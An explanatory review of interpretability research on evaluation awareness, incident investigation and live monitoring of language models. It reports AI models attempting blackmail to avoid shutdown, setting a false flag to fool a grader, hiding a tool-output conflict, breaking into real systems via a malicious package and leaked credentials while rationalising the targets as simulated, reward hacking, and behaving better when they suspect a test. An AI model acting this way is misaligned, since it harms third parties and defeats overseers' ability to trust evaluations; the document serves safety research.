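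*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* examines the same gap in two small trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Its method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, replaces each MLP with an approximation made of readable features, then traces which features raise a probe's score. The researchers also traced which features made the model choose its next word. For example, a model reading a harassment report that quotes abuse may represent the abuse as toxic while correctly predicting a harmless word such as "removed".

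They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. In Gemma, removing the features that mattered only to the toxicity probe lowered the probe's score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next word. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 102. For the other concepts, removing the features specific to the next word changed it in 92% to 100% of cases. The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed the next word 25% of the time in Gemma and had almost no effect on the probe's score in Llama.

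The researchers chose one set of features because it influenced the next word and the other partly because it did not, so some of the separation in this result was almost guaranteed. The fall from 103 to 41 is more informative, because it means that well over half of the toxicity score came from features with no apparent role in choosing the next word. The test covered only the next word, so the model could still have used those features for later ones.

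## Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In activations, it would appear as a representation of the situation as a test. Developers decide whether to release a model partly on the basis of tests, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in use. People can check a toxicity probe by reading the text it scored, but they can't look up whether a model suspects a test.

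In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised Anthropic's tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The same month, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had withheld the full results of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku often said these scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

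Counting how often a model remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test has become less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility itself fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only these remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware.

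Asking the model whether it suspects a test has problems too. The question may prompt it to put together clues that it hadn't connected while working, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Reading Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of suspicion in the model's activations instead. They picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and used an NLA to describe the activation at each token in words. A language model then graded each description, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of its 50 descriptions.

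The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test of the model from those that only mention an exam-like format. For example, "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted, because GPQA is a benchmark for AI models, but a mention of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This agreement shows that the grader interprets descriptions much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

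The team applied the measure to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never said that it was being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Both of those transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can evidently flag a model that is only discussing tests, not just one that thinks it is being tested. The comparison group is also small. A result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use.

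A blackmail test was the exception among the evaluations, because the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus openly said it was being tested. In this test, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus declined to do so without mentioning a test, while the NLA's output described the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

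### Validating the measure without a known answer

Nobody can observe what Opus believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure rose or fell with it. They compared evaluations with ordinary use, and they also steered Opus towards or away from an activation direction associated with being tested. To get this direction, they took the activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and subtracted those on a matched prompt.

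They also had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to be more realistic. One GPQA question gave laboratory measurements and asked which of four compounds had produced them. In the new version, someone who had just made a compound in the lab asked for help identifying it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same checks for a simpler measure based on the J-lens. This measure is the average log-probability the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

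| Check | NLA measure | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations against ordinary use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for Claude Code | Higher than Claude Code on 12 of 16 evaluations, and higher than Claude.ai chats on 10 |
| Steering towards and away from "test" | Moved as expected on all 6 evaluations | Moved as expected on all 6 |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, several within noise | Lower on all 11, and clearly so on 8 |

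The style of the prompts could explain the results of two of these checks. Benchmark questions look different from ordinary requests, so an NLA that relied on style would also give higher readings on evaluations and lower ones on realistic prompts. Style is harder to use as an explanation for the steering result, because the prompt stays the same. But steering adds the concept of a test directly to the activations, so the NLA may only be detecting the concept the researchers added. Together, I think the three checks are good evidence that the measure responds to a representation of testing, and weaker evidence that the model applies that representation to its own situation.

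The two measures also agree fairly well. In transcripts of automated audits of Opus 4.6, the NLA method flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions at the start of the model's turns. The J-lens score separated those positions from 594 unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. In his review of the J-lens work, Nanda thinks this agreement somewhat corroborates both methods, but points out that both rely on the structure of the model's vocabulary space. They could therefore share some errors.

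### Why the percentage is not a degree of belief

The percentage of transcripts that the NLA measure flags depends heavily on the rule that one flagged token is enough to flag a transcript. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it suspects a test 20% of the time.

Suppose the NLA and the grader together wrongly flag one token in 1,000, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm among 50 tokens is

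1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

About 5% of transcripts would then count as aware even if the model never suspected it was being tested. With 200 tokens per transcript, the share would be about 18%. Errors within a transcript probably cluster, which would lower these figures, but nobody has measured by how much.

The rule can also miss real suspicion. If Opus calls the scenario a test in a passage of 20 tokens within a response of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens includes part of that passage only about 22% of the time. This partly explains the low result on the blackmail test, where responses ran to thousands of tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that even the tokens next to Opus's open statements often had descriptions that didn't mention a test. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

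### Probes, and a model with a known label

Probes for evaluation awareness are older than either of these measures. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes difference-in-means probes trained on testing and deployment contexts. The researchers trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in total, and kept the best one for each dataset. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple classifiers that used only the prompt's length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar probes to models of different sizes and reports that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size.

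The labels in this work record whether a text came from an evaluation or from deployment, not whether the model suspected a test. A model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's strange request for a test. A probe can therefore separate the two kinds of text perfectly without detecting suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the probe for one of six models, Nemotron3-49B, separated evaluation from deployment prompts only in the first few layers, so it was probably responding to individual words.

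*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply the missing label for whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught Qwen to use the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the share fell to 0.1%, so the question format alone doesn't determine whether the symbol appears.

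None of the detectors could reliably predict the symbol from activations. Just before the model began its reasoning, the median AUROC across four datasets was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best J-lens score, and 0.632 for the best activation oracle setting. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best of several versions after seeing the results. Steering the model along one direction raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5% to 41%, but the same direction was no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUROC of 0.485.

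These results may not carry over to the suspicion that worries developers most. The trained Qwen recognises exam questions but mostly fails to react to suspicious scenarios, and it used the symbol in only 0.2% of answers on a set of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents. The comparison also didn't include NLAs, which nobody has yet tested against this kind of label.

### Removing the suspicion in the blackmail scenario

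*Verbalizable Representations* describes a test of whether suspicion changes what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does in the blackmail scenario.

The researchers first read Sonnet's activations before it had written anything. The J-lens listed "leverage" and "scandal" while Sonnet processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the news of the shutdown. Just before Sonnet's turn, the J-lens listed "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". These words show that Sonnet had recognised the opportunity for blackmail, but not that it planned to act on it. Sonnet didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

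"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To see whether this recognition was restraining Sonnet, the researchers chose 28 words and fragments with similar meanings, including "simulation", "benchmark" and "testing". They ablated the J-lens directions for all 28 at every token in the middle and later layers, and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times.

| | Unaltered | Ablated |
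|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Sonnet still declined to blackmail in 167 of the ablated runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. So suspicion of a test can't be the only reason it behaved well.

Nanda has a simpler explanation for the 13 attempts. Removing the J-lens direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word. Sonnet reads its own reasoning as it writes. Once it has written that the scenario is clearly a test, it will probably act on that, and if it can't easily write that sentence, it may reason differently. The ablation could then have changed Sonnet's behaviour by changing the text it wrote, even if it still suspected a test.

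Nanda also gives a reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. In the unaltered runs, about 52 responses (29%) didn't mention a test, and none of those led to blackmail either. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate seen after the ablation, there would be only about a 2% chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs. But those 52 runs may have come mostly from versions of the scenario in which blackmail is rare, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

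Studies that edit models' written reasoning give mixed evidence on how much the text affects their behavior. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that editing the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models had at most small effects on their answers.

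The suspicion in Sonnet's activations probably prevented some blackmail, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment compared the altered model only with an unaltered one, so general damage from removing 28 directions could also have contributed to the increase in blackmail. A better experiment would start every run from the same written reasoning, with no mention of a test, and compare removing these directions with removing 28 unrelated ones.

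### What recent system cards report

Anthropic now includes readings of activations in its system cards. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. The readings showed unverbalized awareness in 6.5% of turns, and another 9.4% were unclear. Mythos said it was being tested in 1.1% of turns, but the readings missed nearly three-quarters of these, detecting awareness in only 0.3% of all turns. If they miss unspoken suspicion as often, the true rate is much higher than 6.5%, though any false alarms would lower the estimate.

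Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, verbalized awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The model's internal representations also largely distinguished evaluations from real use, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes what an investigator model found with an NLA, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some, the model seemed to recognise a test, didn't say so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think the environment was fake and took an unauthorised action. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, since a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in what it does. Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these cases.

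Such readings are hard to interpret. In one example, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and repeatedly encouraged the user to see a therapist. No one in the conversation mentioned grading, but the NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". The concept of a grader may have been active in the model, or the NLA may have produced that description because the conversation resembled training data.

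OpenAI's reporting relies more on models' written reasoning. It uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario, such as how an answer will be graded. OpenAI warns that metagaming may become illegible in the chain of thought as training continues. In a correction to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

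Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score that high means the readings connect the model's suspicion that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. This claim about why the model acted rests only on a judge model's interpretation of a transcript and its readings. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos's behaviour.

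A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding environment that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested a single added line in one environment. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work that out. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, the comparison understates the effect of its suspicion.

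## Investigating why a model did something unexpected

To measure whether a model suspects it is being tested, researchers choose the concept first and then look for it. An investigation usually starts instead with a transcript in which a model did something odd, such as replying in the wrong language, and researchers don't yet know which concept to look for.

### The procedure

Investigators first collect several transcripts of the behaviour. They read the activations before, during and after the odd action in each one and look for recurring themes, since a theme that appears in only one transcript may be a coincidence. They use these themes to form a hypothesis, then test it with a method that doesn't rely on the same readings, such as editing the prompt, steering the model, or tracing which features influenced the output. If the tests support the hypothesis, they search the training data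 for whatever could have taught the model the behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start an audit with only vague ideas about why a model acted as it did. These are hard to turn into labels for a probe or a question for an activation oracle. An NLA needs no labels or question, so reading its descriptions can lead them to a possibility that nobody had considered.

The same descriptions are much less useful for confirming a hypothesis, because someone who reads hundreds of them, including their false details, will find a few that fit almost any explanation. An investigator who chose a hypothesis because it fitted the readings can't count those readings as a test of it. Even a correct reading shows only that the model encodes the concept. A false confirmation also does more harm than a false lead, which only wastes the time spent testing it, because a false confirmation ends the investigation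 and may lead the developer to fix the wrong part of training.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, Opus replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the word does not seem to have triggered the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne".

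They then examined five transcripts in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, well before Opus wrote any of it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't simply prone to mentioning foreign languages.

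According to the descriptions, Opus consistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This representation appeared so early, and with so little evidence in the prompt, that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought someone might have translated the prompts of foreign-language examples into English but left the responses untranslated. Training on such pairs would teach a model to guess the original language from faint traces in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

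The transcripts are good evidence that Opus encoded the language early. The explanation is persuasive because it predicted a strange kind of training example before anyone had found one, but the evidence for it is still circumstantial. Anthropic states in its summary that the data caused the switching, but the paper treats the data only as corroboration. To establish the cause, the team would need to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and see whether the switching stopped. Steering against "Russian" before the reply would test whether Opus used that representation.

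### The tool that returned 492

In another case from the same audit, the user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately and a note that users couldn't see tool outputs, so the answer looks like possible deception.

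The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and went back to that stored answer when it replied. Some descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch as it wrote, and had not planned to deceive. A plan should show up before the action it leads to, but NLAs miss a lot, so the absence of deception from the earlier descriptions is only weak evidence against a plan.

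To check the stored-answer hypothesis, the researchers used an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When Opus wrote its reply, it attended to both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to the stored answer.

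This case is better explained than the Russian one. The graph supports the claim that Opus used its stored answer, and because it concerns this specific reply, it also partly explains why Opus wrote 491. A stronger test would be to remove the "ends in 91" features and see whether the reply changed to 492. The graph doesn't explain why Opus didn't mention the discrepancy, which is probably what a safety team would care about most.

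### The false flag, the injection and the bug

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway, and near the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although Mythos Preview never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote.

The readings have no independent check in this case. The NLA's verbalizer may have inferred from the false label on the script that someone was trying to fool a checker, as most readers would. The odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6 makes it more credible that NLAs can find a model's representation of its grader, but it doesn't show that such a representation led to this flag.

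Mythos Preview's other behaviour gives the reading some indirect support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company undid three days of the model's training in February, after it had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where no one had mentioned a reviewer. A model with that habit could well have been thinking of a grader when it set the flag, so the concept of a grader was probably encoded. Whether the concept led the model to set the flag is unknown, but researchers could find out more by ablating it and running the task again.

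The J-lens can also point to this kind of recognition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes readings which showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection and, in a separate example, had noticed a bug in the code it was processing. These are single examples, and they support only the claim that the concepts were encoded. A researcher could ablate "injection" as Sonnet processes the search results and see whether it becomes more likely to obey the hidden instructions. A good first step for the code example would be to apply the lens to the same program with the bug fixed.

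### The auditing game

An investigator in a real case can't look up the right answer, so researchers also test their tools on models with a planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had designed for an earlier auditing game. Its training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score responses during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

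The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the game. It could always talk to the model being audited, and in some runs it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, since noticing the chocolate wasn't enough.

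In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for the incriminating text. To avoid this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text only.

Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA across the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the game. They had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

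Searching the training data could work just as well. When agents could search only the first-stage documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA helped in that condition, mainly by linking an oddity the agent had already seen to its cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

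Two things complicate this result. The researchers built the NLA from copies of the flawed model, so the verbalizer already had the invented paper in its weights. When it labelled a chocolate recipe as a reward-model bias, it could have relied on what it learned in training instead of on the activation. That may not matter to an auditor, since the knowledge comes from the suspect model either way, but it weakens the claim that the concept was encoded at that token. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole result, because NLAs for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which seems fair but favours agents that have a tool for reading them.

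### Why planted flaws are easier to find

The flaw in this game had a single cause, and the training documents named it. The researchers also knew which part of the model to examine, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle. They would have missed the root cause with an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model. The agent's instructions stated that there was a root cause, so it never had to consider whether the behaviour was harmless or had several unrelated sources.

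The J-lens readings of model organisms have the same advantage. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Training a model hard towards one narrow aim should make the words for that aim prominent. A flaw that emerges by accident from thousands of training tasks may have no single word that names it and no document that describes it. Failure on a model organism is therefore a bad sign for a tool, but success is much weaker evidence that the tool will find accidental flaws.

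### Did Mythos 5 know it was on the real internet?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. According to the prompts, the test environment had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and left it connected.

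The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It spent most of the session trying to register an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, and then published a malicious package there. Fifteen outside machines, probably all owned by security companies that scan new uploads, installed the package. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Throughout the session, Mythos 5 generally called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning.

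Anthropic at first accepted Claude's explanation. In July it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September it said that it shouldn't have made such a strong claim about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Activation readings ought to help determine whether Mythos 5 knew the targets were real.

Most of the new evidence came from other methods. Anthropic showed each tool output to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the copies hadn't read an instruction saying there was no internet access.

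The researchers also replayed the transcript from chosen points with edited evidence. When they added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned the original plan only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

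Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions inconsistently. When it conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. It was about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% versus 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

### What the activations added

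Anthropic used an NLA and the template lens to look for doubts that Mythos 5 didn't express. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions suggesting that it was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt that it was simulated.

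Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the difference in the lens readings is small and Anthropic reports no comparison figure for the NLA. Interpreting the 19% would require knowing how often the NLA gives the same signal when a model works in an environment that really is simulated.

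The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for Stripe, the payments company, while the NLA described the page that had loaded as a real Stripe page. This could mean that Mythos 5 privately believed the page was genuine, or that the page had the buttons and card fields of a working checkout rather than an error message.

The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation. They ran the NLA five times on each of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. They counted an answer only if at least ten of its tokens showed these signs in at least three of the five runs. This left 103 answers, or 4%, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since Mythos 5 was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation.

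A second incident, involving an unreleased research model, allowed a better comparison. Anthropic asked this model whether it would go on if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but carried on anyway in 210 of those, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signal in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

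This comparison is weaker than it looks. If the second group consisted of the remaining 15 answers, then even with the same underlying rate of about 4.8%, the chance of finding no signal would be

(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 48%

A larger set of answers in which the model stops would make the absence of a signal much more informative.

Anthropic could explain much of the third incident without reading activations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real. Inserting a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference. A banner stating that access wasn't permitted cut the share of runs in which Opus acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero.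 Opus evidently went ahead because it assumed it had permission.

No comparable test links the readings of Mythos 5 to what it did. The "this is real" signal may show that the model encoded a doubt, but not that the doubt had any effect or that Mythos 5 was lying. Researchers could test for an effect by strengthening that representation where the NLA found it and checking whether Mythos 5 stopped.

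Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had already reported a related problem. The model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive. Yet Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits, and reading activations can't reveal how a model would handle a situation it has never been put in.

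### Looking for the cause in training

Investigating the Russian replies led to a specific fault in the training data, but Anthropic found no single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets a task continue. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked. They didn't become more common as training went on, so training didn't seem to be rewarding them directly.

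One good lead was that Anthropic, while developing Mythos 5, had dropped some early training tasks designed to teach the model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. To test whether such tasks matter, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a broader set of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored about 4.1. Because this experiment changed the training itself, it is stronger causal evidence than finding suspicious examples in a dataset, although it used only 12 simulated scenarios.

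Anthropic used the same approach to study reward hacking. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat in, then tested it on simulated incidents. One was a simplified version of an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed. The model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Training that rewards cheating can evidently be enough to produce this behaviour, at least in simulation, but that doesn't mean it caused any of the real incidents.

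Anthropic has also agreed to have its four incidents independently investigated by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents.

### The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also misbehaved in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had given it internet access on purpose. UK AISI ran 122 tests on several models in July 2026 and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious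 code into someone else's software. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code.

To investigate why the model acted as it did, the institute recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines what Mythos 5 did and wrote in these simulations, and how it answered questions about the limits of its task. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

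Mythos 5's actions contradicted what it said when asked. This contradiction is clearer evidence of a problem than an NLA signal in 19% of actions, and researchers can look for it without access to a model's activations. The model's motive is still somewhat uncertain, because the question itself may have prompted the answer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This approach depends less on determining what the model believed.

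## Running a monitor on live traffic

A monitor on live traffic has to score every conversation as it happens, whatever its length or subject, while an investigator can choose which transcripts to read and spend a day on one. Nearly all live conversations are harmless. A monitor that does well in a laboratory test can fail on live traffic because it takes too much compute, raises too many false alarms, or has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

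### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 9,999 harmless ones. A monitor with that rate and 95% recall would also catch 95 of the harmful conversations, but fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take a person about 1,680 hours.

The same calculation works for any monitor if we put it in terms of odds:

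odds after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

Here the odds of harm before an alarm are about 1 to 10,000, and the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate is 95, so the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 105. Raising recall to 100% would increase the ratio only to 100, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 950. When harmful cases are rare, a developer who wants alarms worth reading should therefore reduce the false-positive rate first.

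The usual way to do this is to run a second check on the conversations the monitor flags. If that check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps about 86 of the 95 real cases and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Nearly half the remaining alarms are real, and reviewing them all takes about 31 hours. The second check handles only 1% of the traffic, so it can use far more compute per conversation than the monitor does. But the system now misses about 14 harmful conversations instead of 5.

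These figures are right only if the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely. If both respond to the word "explosive", a harmless conversation that sets off one will probably set off the other. Suppose the extra check wrongly keeps 10% of the monitor's false alarms instead of 1%. About 1,000 false alarms then remain, and only 8% of alarms are real. The extra check could perform this badly and still flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, so its developers need to measure its false-positive rate on conversations that the monitor has already flagged.

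Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. In the example, the monitor misses 5 harmful conversations among about 990,000 that it doesn't flag. Someone who read 1,000 of those 990,000 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Developers therefore have to estimate recall from attacks they write themselves or pay other people to attempt, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those attacks resemble real ones.

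### Getting activations from a busy server

McKenzie and colleagues' probe needed about a millionth of the computation that a language model would need to read each conversation, because the probe used activations that already existed. Meyoyan and Del Corro point out in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* that separate safety models also add delay, take up memory and complicate the system. Their classifiers produce a label during the same pass through the model that generates the reply.

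Collecting the activations takes more engineering than this suggests. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes the difficulty of capturing them from the software that runs large models. To keep its chips busy, this software joins the tokens from many users' requests into one long row. It also splits long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes. The monitoring code therefore has to track which conversation each activation belongs to, and a probe that combines scores across tokens has to carry its running total from one chunk to the next.

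Saving every activation for later analysis is rarely practical. If each activation has 4,096 entries of two bytes each, a million-token prompt produces about 8 gigabytes at a single layer. A live monitor therefore normally scores activations as the model produces them, then discards them. Methods that need much more computation per activation, such as an NLA that writes about 500 tokens to describe one, are better suited to checking a few flagged conversations later.

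### Harmful requests inside very long prompts

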